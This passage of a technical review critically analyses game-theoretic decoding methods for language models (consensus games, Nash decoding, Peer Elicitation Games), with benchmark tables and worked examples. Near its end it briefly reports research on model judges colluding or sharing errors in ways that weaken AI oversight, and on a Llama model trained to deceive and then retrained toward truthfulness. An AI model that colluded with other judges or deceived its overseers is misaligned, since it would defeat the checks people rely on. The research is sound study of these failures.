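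The search ends when both players rank the answers in the same order and the largest difference between the players falls below a chosen tolerance. In the running example, this can happen after one update, with a largest difference of only 0.003. Each player then scores the answers almost equally, with Honolulu narrowly first.

That agreement may not last. With the appendix's anchor, the generator goes back to Chicago at the next update and doesn't return to Honolulu until about iteration 18. In a run of 500 rounds, Zhang and colleagues similarly saw the game settle on one solution and then shift to another. They interpret this as exploring several equilibria. The answer can therefore depend on when the search stops.

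### Separating equilibria and collusion

In a separating equilibrium, a player acts differently depending on its private information. The generator's private information is the correctness signal, so the generator must send different answers for "correct" and "incorrect". Zhang and colleagues require separation to prevent collusion, which they define as an equilibrium unrelated to the signal. Separation does rule out the example of the lookout who always hangs one lantern.

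Hagen and colleagues use "collusion" in a different sense, to mean two players reinforcing each other's wrong answer. Separation does not prevent this, although they write that it prevents this too. A code and its reverse are both fully separating, and Zhang and colleagues use this pair to prove that the basic signalling game has several equilibria.

The Chicago equilibrium from the consensus game gives a numerical test. Hagen and colleagues require the generator's probability for each candidate to differ between the two signals by more than 0.005, and they apply the same threshold to the difference between the discriminator's probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" for each candidate. The generator's difference is 0.988 at the wrong equilibrium and 0.982 at the right one. The discriminator's smallest difference at the wrong equilibrium is 0.970, nearly 200 times the threshold.

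The test can also reject a good agreement. If the generator sends an absurd candidate less than 0.5% of the time under both signals, the difference for that candidate is below the threshold, no matter how well the players agree on the other candidates.

### Claims about convergence

Zhang and colleagues found that their game reached agreement within about 100 rounds on one multiple-choice science question, whereas the consensus game fluctuated and needed 3,000. They describe 100 rounds as typical, though they write in an appendix that their game usually converges within 500. Jacob and colleagues measured 40 microseconds per round, and at that speed 3,000 rounds take 0.12 seconds and 100 take 0.004.

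A table in the same paper lists the consensus game's convergence as "No guarantee" and lists the new game as reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium. This comparison is unfair because piKL's regret bound already gives the consensus game the same weak guarantee. Only last-iterate convergence remains unproved for the consensus game.

The proof for the new game is also less secure than the table suggests. It relies on the claim that every round shrinks the distance between the players by at least a fixed factor (0.9 with the usual settings), but includes no derivation of this from the update rule. In the running example with the appendix's anchor, the difference grows from 0.003 to 0.005 between the second and third iterations, which contradicts the claim. Even a valid proof of this kind would show only that the players end up agreeing.

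### Accuracy of the new game

| Benchmark | Model | ER-D | Bayesian Decoding Game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 39.9 | 40.5 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 13B | 45.1 | 46.9 | +1.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 7B | 71.5 | 75.3 | +3.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 13B | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 58.3 | 59.6 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13B | 61.4 | 62.2 | +0.8 |
| RACE-High | 7B | 56.4 | 57.7 | +1.3 |
| RACE-High | 13B | 62.8 | 60.3 | −2.5 |

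The average gain is 1.1 points. The 2.5-point loss on RACE-High is worth taking seriously because it amounts to nearly 90 questions, while the 0.8-point gain on ARC-Challenge amounts to about nine. On the GSM8K maths problems, the new game gained 0.7 points with the smaller model and lost 0.3 with the larger one. Since the ER-D scores come from the original paper, differences in code or prompts could account for some of these results. The new game also changes the payoff, the updates and the stopping rule together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each.

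Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rankings help people. Participants sorted ten written solutions to a school maths problem into correct, incorrect and ambiguous. They did this with no hint and then, on other problems, with a ranking from each game. They were faster and more accurate with the new game's ranking. However, the printed questionnaire puts the task without hints first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

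### Near-synonyms in free-form answers

Stopping when the players' rankings match works poorly if candidates overlap in meaning. Both players may favor answers that identify the liver in an image but rank "liver" and "hepatic region" in different orders. Hagen and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied the game to medical images.

To build a set of candidate answers, the model first answers each question repeatedly at two temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common. A program strips filler words and punctuation from the answers, and sampling stops after eight distinct answers or 16 attempts. SapBERT, a model trained on biomedical terms, then turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists.

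Their stopping rule uses the Wasserstein distance. Turning one distribution into another means moving probability between answers, and each move counts as the amount moved multiplied by the distance in meaning. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. The rule divides this distance by the discriminator's smallest difference between "correct" and "incorrect" over the candidates, and stops the search when the result falls below 0.2. Early in the game that difference is small, so dividing by it raises the result and keeps the search going.

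Suppose, with invented numbers, that "liver" and "hepatic region" are 0.1 apart and "spleen" is 0.6 from both. The discriminator's probabilities of "correct" are 0.72 for liver, 0.90 for hepatic region and 0.18 for spleen. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Liver has the smallest gap between the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. The first row of the table shows this case. In the other two rows, the discriminator's scores for hepatic region and spleen are swapped.

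| Generator: liver, hepatic region, spleen | Discriminator, rescaled | Wasserstein distance | Divided by 0.44 | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.27 | No |

The order-matching rule would continue the search in all three cases. The new rule stops in the first, which is sensible because only the near-synonyms are swapped. But it also stops in the second, where the generator's top answer is the liver and the discriminator's is the spleen. How often it stops despite such a disagreement depends on the threshold and on SapBERT's distances.

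The search uses the distances in meaning only to decide when to stop. The players still rank each wording separately, so a right answer can lose when its probability is split among synonyms.

On VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, the new rule cut the average number of iterations by 20%, from 25.2 to 20.2. Five iterations take about 0.2 milliseconds at the speed that Jacob and colleagues measured. The rule therefore saves very little time in practice, because generating up to 16 answers takes far longer and the rule must compute a Wasserstein distance at every iteration.

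### Gains by model size

This table gives the percentage of answers that the judging model accepted as correct. "Classic" is the game with the order-matching rule.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy decoding | Discriminator | Classic | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.5 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.5 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
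| VQA-RAD | Gemma-3-4B | 40.0 | 40.8 | 42.7 | 42.3 |
| VQA-RAD | MedGemma-4B | 54.0 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| PathVQA | Qwen3-VL-2B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| PathVQA | Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.0 | 13.3 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| PathVQA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| PathVQA | Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| PathVQA | MedGemma-4B | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.9 |

Hagen and colleagues conclude that the game helps small models most. On VQA-RAD, the Wasserstein version gains 3.5 points over greedy decoding for the 2B model and loses 1.2 for the 8B model. But the gain does not shrink steadily with size, since the 4B model gains more than the 2B model on both benchmarks. Using the discriminator alone produces the same pattern on VQA-RAD, with changes of +2.2, +4.4 and −0.7 points for the 2B, 4B and 8B Qwen models. The effect of size may therefore come from sampling several answers and checking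 them, whether or not the players negotiate.

The discriminator alone also beats the classic game in four of the ten rows, including Qwen3-VL-4B on VQA-RAD, where it scores 40.9 against 39.4. The two stopping rules are about equally accurate, and each is ahead in five rows.

The game has a clearer advantage when answers must match the reference word for word. On VQA-RAD, the Wasserstein version's answer matched more often than the discriminator's choice did for all five models, by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The judge accepts synonyms and finds a smaller advantage, so the game may help more with finding the usual phrase than with getting the medical content right.

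### Nash decoding

Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Nash Equilibrium Text*, use a game that needs neither a candidate list nor a discriminator. Every token position in the text is a player, and its possible actions are all the tokens in the vocabulary. A player's payoff is the log-probability of its token given the prompt and all the other tokens, including the later ones. A text x is an equilibrium when, for every position i,

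x_i = the token v that maximises p(v | all the other tokens, prompt)

Ordinary left-to-right decoding can miss such a text because it never revises a token. When Jafari and colleagues prompted GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for the capital of Spain, it generated "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain." After "The city of", the model assigned a probability of 10.4% to Barcelona and 9.0% to Madrid. Given the rest of the sentence as well, the probabilities were 33.4% for Madrid and 26.6% for Barcelona. Replacing that one token with Madrid produced an equilibrium.

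Their procedure, Nash decoding, works as follows:

1. At every position, compute the gap between the probability of the best token and that of the current one.
2. Replace the token with the largest gap.
3. Repeat until no gap exceeds a tolerance ε.

The main theorem is that this process must end. The probability of a text equals the probability of one token given the others, multiplied by the probability of the others. A replacement leaves the second factor unchanged, so it multiplies the text's probability by at least 1 + the gap, which is at least 1 + ε when the tolerance is ε. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a text that starts with probability p₀ needs at most log(1/p₀) / log(1 + ε) replacements. For the Barcelona sentence, whose log-probability is −20.3, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a limit of about 2,040, though only one replacement was needed.

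Any greedy text that isn't already an equilibrium therefore leads to a more probable text. Jafari and colleagues construct an artificial distribution in which the advantage grows exponentially with length, reaching a factor of about 500 at 20 tokens. They note that a higher probability doesn't ensure a correct answer, and no player in this game judges whether the text is true.

### Results and costs

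For most experiments, Jafari and colleagues used masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. The table compares two left-to-right models with ModernBERT-Large, a masked model with 395 million parameters. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer by combining the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer.

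| Benchmark | ModernBERT, one pass | ModernBERT, Nash decoding | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | OLMo-1.7 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 39.5 | 58.1 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical conclusions) | 5.9 | 24.3 | 23.8 | 19.7 |
| CLAPNQ (long answers from a passage) | 7.0 | 38.0 | 30.6 | 30.1 |

The left-to-right models are old, and some comparisons are less favorable to ModernBERT. On CoQA, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters scores 58.4, slightly above ModernBERT. Every system also had to write an answer exactly as long as the reference, a length that a real user couldn't specify. Word overlap is also a weak test, since copying the entire passage would score 50.7 on CLAPNQ.

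A more informative comparison tests both methods on the same model. Jafari and colleagues used an instruction-tuned ModernBERT to compare Nash decoding with a method that fills the most confident position first and never revises it. Nash decoding scored 1.2 points higher on CoQA, 0.4 on PubMedQA and 0.3 on CLAPNQ, though the last difference could easily be due to chance. It made about 7, 33 and 48 times as many calls to the model, respectively.

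Checking for an equilibrium is slow because it means hiding each position in turn. In timed runs, the standard ModernBERT took about 0.5 seconds per question on CoQA, 10.5 on PubMedQA and 17.4 on CLAPNQ. Falcon, a left-to-right model with 7.2 billion parameters, took 0.26, 0.8 and 1.1 seconds.

The theorem also assumes that all the conditional probabilities come from a single distribution over whole texts, but those of a masked model may not. When they don't, raising one token's probability can make the rest of the text less plausible. In a test on 500 passages, 494 reached an equilibrium and six returned to an earlier text and would have cycled forever. Only 71.5% of the replacements produced the increase that the theorem predicts, measured by the product of the model's token probabilities.

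As in the consensus game, the starting point affects the result. On PubMedQA, another masked model, Ettin-400m, scored 22.8 when it could fill and revise positions in any order from the start, but 17.4 when it first filled them from left to right.

Some equilibrium texts are wrong or useless. When asked where to find a composite cone volcano, ModernBERT produced a text that called shield volcanoes composite and then contrasted them with shield volcanoes. When asked who takes photos of planes in the air, it repeated the question, added the prompt's instruction and repeated the question again. The repetition is stable because each copy makes the other's words more probable, and the players can change only one token at a time.

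## Replacing one discriminator with several

Chen and colleagues object that the consensus game can reward the discriminator for accepting a wrong answer. If the generator sends a wrong answer when the label is "correct", the discriminator earns 1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it.

This incentive is large in the running example's Chicago equilibrium. A discriminator that kept its starting policy against the generator's strategy would earn 0.34 on average. Adopting the generator's reversed code raises this to 0.98, while the penalty for leaving the starting policy is only 0.20.

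Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called Peer Elicitation Games, which uses several discriminators and rewards each one according to how its verdicts relate to those of the others. The generator's label no longer affects a discriminator's reward, so a discriminator gains nothing directly by agreeing when the generator is wrong.

### Paying for informative agreement

A payment rule is incentive compatible if no player can gain by misreporting its private judgement while the others report theirs honestly. With c_i for player i's judgement, r_i for any report it could make instead, and c_−i for the other players' honest reports, the condition is

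u_i(c_i, c_−i) ≥ u_i(r_i, c_−i)

Peer prediction is designed to meet this condition when nobody can check the answers, as with restaurant reviews. It pays people based on how their reports compare with one another. Paying for simple agreement would not work, because reviewers could agree perfectly by always writing "good" without visiting a restaurant. A reviewer with an unusual opinion would also gain by hiding it.

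A better rule is to pay players for mutual information, which measures how much one player's reports reveal about another's. Someone who always writes "good" reveals nothing. But the standard measure contains a logarithm, and according to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), no formula can estimate it without bias from a finite number of reports. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) replaces it with a determinant, which is ad − bc for a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d). This needs only multiplication and subtraction, so as few as four yes-or-no tasks give a payment that is correct on average.

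### The method step by step

Chen and colleagues apply Kong's payment to language models as follows:

1. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a question and a correctness signal, and produces an answer.
2. Three discriminators separately report whether the answer is correct. One is the same Qwen model, and the others are the two DeepSeek models from the re-run of ER-D.
3. After eight questions, the program splits them into two batches. For each pair of discriminators, it makes one 2 × 2 table per batch, counting how often the pair gave each combination of reports.
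4. The program multiplies the determinants of the two tables. A discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over its peers.
5. Each discriminator updates its probabilities by mirror descent. This multiplies the probability of each report by exp(η × the rate at which the expected payment rises with that probability), then rescales. The learning rate η is 0.1, and the process repeats ten times.
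6. The majority vote becomes the verdict. The generator earns 1 if the verdict matches its signal, and updates its own probabilities in the same way.

The updates change stored probabilities without changing the models' weights. They took under 20 seconds for all the datasets on an older graphics card, though collecting the initial probabilities took about ten minutes per 1,000 questions.

### Working out a payment

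Suppose discriminators A and B each label the same eight answers "correct" or "incorrect". The tables below count the answers by label, with A's labels in the rows and B's in the columns, and "correct" first in both.

| A's strategy | First batch | Second batch | Determinants | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (2, 1), (0, 1) | 4 and 2 | 8 |
| Always "correct" | (2, 2), (0, 0) | (2, 2), (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
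| Reverses every report | (0, 2), (2, 0) | (0, 1), (2, 1) | −4 and −2 | 8 |

Always saying "correct" earns nothing, which removes one of the poor equilibria of the signalling game. Reversing every report earns as much as honesty, because the two minus signs cancel. Kong uses two batches partly so that people with opposite tastes still earn money for informative reports. But because of the same cancellation, the payment can't distinguish the truth from a consistent inversion of it.

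One formula covers all three cases. If A misreports a fraction a of the answers it thinks are correct and a fraction b of those it thinks are incorrect, its average payment is the honest payment multiplied by (1 − a − b)². Misreporting 10% of each kind reduces the payment to 64% of the honest payment. Kong proves that no strategy earns more on average than honesty, whatever the other players do. If at least one peer with related judgements is honest, honesty earns strictly more than every strategy except a consistent relabelling.

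These results are about average payments, and single payments vary widely. Suppose half the answers are correct, and two discriminators are each right 80% of the time with independent errors. Their payment from eight tasks averages 1.17, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. A single payment can be negative, although Chen and colleagues write that it never is.

### What the guarantees assume

Chen and colleagues also state that the discriminators converge to a unique, truthful Nash equilibrium, but the payment rule alone has other equilibria. If every discriminator reverses its reports, none can gain by being the only one to change. The same is true if they all always say "correct", since the payment is then zero whatever any one of them does.

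The convergence proof avoids these cases by keeping every policy close to a truthful reference policy. Chen and colleagues suggest doing this by starting from a model fine-tuned to be truthful, but their experiments use models without that training. The proof also assumes that the payment is concave (curves downwards) near the reference policy. The expression (1 − a − b)² curves upwards, so the assumption fails for this payment.

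Kong's theorem requires that the tasks be similar and that each player treat them all the same way. Chen and colleagues tried to ensure similarity by controlling which subjects appeared in each round. When they increased the number of questions per round from 4 to 15, accuracy fell slightly on the three harder benchmarks, perhaps because the larger sets were more varied.

The theorem also requires that players do not communicate and that each report depends only on the player's own judgement. Otherwise, discriminators could agree to call every long answer "correct" without checking any facts. If half the answers in each batch of four were long, each pair would earn 4 × 4 = 16, twice the honest payment in the example.

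An honest report can be false even when every assumption holds. If a discriminator wrongly judges that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it reports honestly by accepting "Chicago". If all three discriminators make this error, their honest reports produce a unanimous wrong verdict.

Chen and colleagues further assume that the discriminators' errors are independent once the truth is known. They justify this by running the models separately, which prevents communication but does not remove shared mistakes learned from similar training data. Kong's honesty theorem holds without independence, but a second theorem, that average payments rank players by the quality of their information, requires it.

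To see why, suppose half the answers are correct, discriminator A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. The table gives their average payments from eight tasks.

| B's and C's errors | A's payment | B's payment | C's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.84 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Identical | 1.84 | 9.92 | 9.92 |

When the discriminators' errors are independent, the most accurate one earns the most. When B and C make identical mistakes, they earn more than five times as much as A and can outvote it whenever they are wrong.

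### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

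The setting closest to Peer Elicitation Games is one in which two models judge the same fixed claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

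If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept 4% of false claims. The average correlation between models' answers was 0.25, and at that correlation the judges would both accept 8%.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the errors they shared. When Gorbett and colleagues used one type of probe to read the models' judgements from their internal activations, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. A judge that differs more from the others can still be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

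Recent commercial models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) measured error correlations for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the benchmark, the correlations averaged 0.40 to 0.53 within model families and 0.38 to 0.46 across them. Forecasting errors may be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

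Extra judges add less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as k / [1 + (k − 1)φ], where φ is the average correlation between their errors. On one task, nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, three discriminators would be worth about 1.7 independent votes.

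Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on that task, compared with 71.8% for its best member, but scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best member on two other tasks. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using a standard statistical model of the judges' errors recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

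The three discriminators in Peer Elicitation Games are less diverse than they may seem, because two are Qwen models and one of those is also the generator. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which judges its own answers in Peer Elicitation Games, the correlation between score and similarity was 0.60 after controlling for the judged models' accuracy.

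### The reported scores

On all four benchmarks, the final vote was more accurate than both the strongest discriminator and the plain vote, which combines the discriminators' original judgements.

| Benchmark | Plain vote | Strongest discriminator alone | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.18 | 90.43 | 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.68 | 82.91 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 50.75 | 62.72 | 70.73 |
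| GPQA | 9.15 | 17.41 | 22.54 |

On ARC-Challenge, the method beats the plain vote by 16.3 points, but using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone would have gained 12.2 of them. The remaining 4.1 points are about 48 questions. On MMLU, the method beats Qwen alone by 8.0 points, which is harder to dismiss. Its GPQA score is still below chance.

Chen and colleagues also note that their small models beat LLaMA-65B on ARC-Challenge, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as a discriminator, beats LLaMA-65B by 27 points before the game begins.

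A plain vote is a weak baseline when one model is much better than the others, as Qwen was on ARC-Challenge. If the three models cast yes-or-no votes with independent errors and the accuracy each had alone on that benchmark, the best vote would weight each model by its log-odds of being correct. These weights are 1.58 for Qwen and 0.29 and 0.40 for the other two, so the vote would always follow Qwen, whose weight is larger than the other two combined.

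### How much could be pooling?

After the updates, the two DeepSeek models scored 86.15 and 85.98 on ARC-Challenge, gains of 29 and 26 points. Qwen rose from 82.91 to 85.04. An incentive for honesty does not explain such large changes. If the initial judgements were honest, they were already the best reports under Kong's theorem, so the incentive would not have led the discriminators to change them.

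The payment formula suggests another explanation. Let x be a discriminator's probability of calling one answer in the first batch "correct", y its peer's probability for the same answer, and ȳ the peer's average over the n answers in that batch. The expected payment from this peer rises with x at the rate

n × (y − ȳ) × D₂

where D₂ is the expected determinant for the second batch. If the two discriminators tend to agree there, D₂ is positive. Each update then moves the discriminator towards accepting answers that its peer rates above average, and towards rejecting the others. Its own opinion of the answer does not appear in the expression.

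The update therefore pools the models' opinions, giving more influence to peers that agree with the discriminator on the other batch. It also passes information about each question between the discriminators, a kind of communication that Kong's theorem rules out. The pooling may well be useful, but the theorem is about honesty and doesn't explain why pooling would improve accuracy.

An experiment with a different peer-prediction rule supports this distinction. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it by rewarding answers that helped predict other models' answers. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training ordinary Llama models with the same rewards had little effect, as one would expect if they already reported what they believed. The paper's theorems, like Kong's, do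 not cover collusion between players.

Peer prediction makes the most sense where someone has a reason to mislead. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) uses it to score the sources that a search system summarises, some of which may be adversarial. The discriminators in Peer Elicitation Games have no such motive at the start, because the program reads their initial probabilities directly.

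One example from Chen and colleagues raises a more basic problem. It shows how three discriminators judged eight answers, six of them right, to ARC-Challenge questions. The majority vote judged five of the eight correctly before the updates and six after them, but only because it then accepted all eight. Two discriminators initially rejected a wrong answer about the cracks in the ice on Jupiter's moon Europa, but after the updates all three accepted it.

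Both Qwen-based discriminators came to call every answer "correct", which earns a payment of zero. This is only one example, but if the benchmark scores count verdicts in the same way, a vote that accepts everything would score the same as the generator. The published tables don't give the generator's accuracy on its own, so they can't rule out this explanation. Reporting that accuracy would show whether it is right. Averaging the three models' original probabilities for each answer would show how well simple pooling works without payments.

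## Testing whether the agreed answer is true

Three discriminators that accept every answer agree perfectly, but you can't tell from their agreement which answers are right. Jacob and colleagues nevertheless write that better agreement between generator and discriminator, which they call coherence, improves accuracy on factual tasks. Their result tables report accuracy but not agreement, so readers can't tell from them whether the answers improved on the questions where the generator and discriminator came to agree.

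Agreement, stability, accuracy and truthfulness are easy to confuse. Suppose someone asks a model whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. If the generator answers yes and the discriminator accepts that answer, the two agree. If the model still answers yes when the user rewords the question, its answer is stable. The model may also be accurate, in that it gets most questions right on a science exam, but it is not truthful on this question, which many people get wrong. The consensus game rewards only agreement, so any gain in accuracy or truthfulness has to come from information already in the starting scores.

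### Why agreement can help

If the generator and discriminator each choose correctly between two candidate answers 70% of the time, with independent errors, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. They are therefore right about 84% of the time when they agree.

They disagree on the other 42% of questions. A rule that knows only which answer each mode prefers can do no better than toss a coin there, which brings overall accuracy back to 70%. To do better, the rule has to use how strongly each mode prefers its answer. Suppose that each mode's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one by a fixed amount plus normally distributed noise. Adding the two differences and choosing the answer that comes out ahead gives these accuracies:

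| Correlation between the two modes' noise | Accuracy of the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 72.8% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

Combining the modes gains up to seven points in this example, but much less when their errors overlap. A game could at best match simple addition here, because no rule beats it.

The search also hides a useful warning, because a user who sees only the final strategies can't tell which answers the modes disagreed on.

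### Errors that both modes share

Both modes prefer the same wrong answer on 9% of questions, and no search over their scores can be expected to correct those answers. As the Michelle Obama example showed, the payoff doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. The penalty that guards against the Nairobi equilibrium doesn't help either, because it keeps the players near what the model already favours, even when that is a misconception.

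Zhang and colleagues call an output "specious" when both players accept it and it seems correct but is wrong. They try to detect such outputs after their own game ends. A program labels the higher-ranked half of the candidates "correct" and the lower half "incorrect", then gradually mixes in a second score for how clear each candidate is. The candidates whose order changes first count as specious, and those at the top and bottom count as valid. This can catch borderline candidates, but a misconception that both players strongly favour would rank at the top and usually pass as valid.

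### The most that choosing between the modes could achieve

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors a better choice between the modes could fix. On ARC-Challenge with LLaMA-13B, the generator is right on 51.9% of questions and the discriminator on 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that the two modes' first choices differ on 59.1% of questions. The following calculation combines results from separate experiments and appears in neither paper.

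Let a be the percentage of questions that both modes get right. At least one of them is then right on 51.9 + 48.5 − a = 100.4 − a per cent. Two limits on a follow from the disagreement rate:

- The modes agree whenever both are right, and they agree on 40.9% of questions. So a is at most 40.9, and at least one mode is right on 59.5% or more.
- The modes disagree whenever exactly one is right, which happens on 100.4 − 2a per cent of questions. This can't exceed 59.1%, so a is at least 20.65, and at least one mode is right on no more than 79.8%.

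ER-D's score of 61.4% would be close to the best possible if at least one of the two modes were right on only 59.5% of questions, but that would require the modes never to choose the same wrong option. With three wrong options, even unrelated mistakes would coincide a third of the time. If the modes' mistakes coincide at least that often, one or both modes are right on at least 69.6% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between them would then beat ER-D by 8 to 18 points, and the modes would share a wrong answer on 10% to 20% of questions.

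The range limits any rule that picks one of the two first choices, but ER-D can also pick a third option. Normalisation alone raises the generator's score from 51.9% to 59.3%, and some of the newly correct answers may be ones that neither mode originally ranked first.

### Results on TruthfulQA

Shared errors matter most on questions that people commonly get wrong, because a model learns from what people write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions on subjects including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

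Jacob and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and ranked them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 33.41 | 33.05 |
| Raw product | 34.79 ± 0.90 | 36.30 ± 0.37 |
| Self-contrastive | 34.91 ± 0.57 | 34.61 ± 1.33 |
| Discriminator | 34.17 ± 1.19 | 39.05 ± 1.42 |
| ER-G | 34.61 ± 0.99 | 39.83 ± 2.20 |
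| ER-D | 34.27 ± 0.39 | 38.63 ± 1.76 |

With the smaller model, all five rankings score within 0.74 points of one another, and self-contrastive ranking does best. With the larger model, ER-G gains 6.8 points over greedy decoding, but the discriminator alone gains 6.0. ER-G's 0.78-point lead over the discriminator is well within the variation between runs, and ER-D does slightly worse than the discriminator.

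Jacob and colleagues also point out that ER-G improves with model size on a benchmark where larger models tend to do worse. They take this as evidence that equilibrium ranking can counter the trend. But the discriminator without the game improves by 4.9 points, almost as much as ER-G's 5.2.

The scores don't measure truth directly. An answer counts as correct if it overlaps more with a list of correct reference answers than with a list of incorrect ones. The measure of overlap is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the words and short phrases that two texts have in common. This invented case shows how it can fail:

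| Text | Words of the model's answer that it contains |
|---|---|
| Model's answer: "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will not get arthritis" | 12 of 12 |
| Incorrect reference: "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will get arthritis" | 11 of 12 |
| Correct reference: "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles" | 5 of 12 |

The model's answer is true, but it counts as false because it differs from the misconception by a single "not". An answer also has more incorrect texts to resemble, since the average question has 4.12 incorrect reference answers and 3.47 correct ones, according to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). *TruthfulQA* (2021) had already described a better automatic measure, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human verdicts that predicted people's ratings of other models' answers with 90% to 96% accuracy.

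TruthfulQA is still widely used, but researchers now trust it less. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. They found little sign that existing models had exploited the weakness. They also reported that the most capable models now often score highest, so the benchmark no longer separates truthfulness from general ability as clearly as it did in 2021.

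The two-option version has a similar problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without the question as input, it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% when they left out the count of negative words. The questions concern misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial, and a discriminator that favors denials could appear truthful. They released a subset of 476 pairs on which the six features barely help identify the correct answer.

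### Contrast-consistent search

Other researchers have tried to find what a model knows by looking for consistency in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and gives each text a probability of being true. For each question, training minimises

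[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both texts a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is the best possible score. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe.

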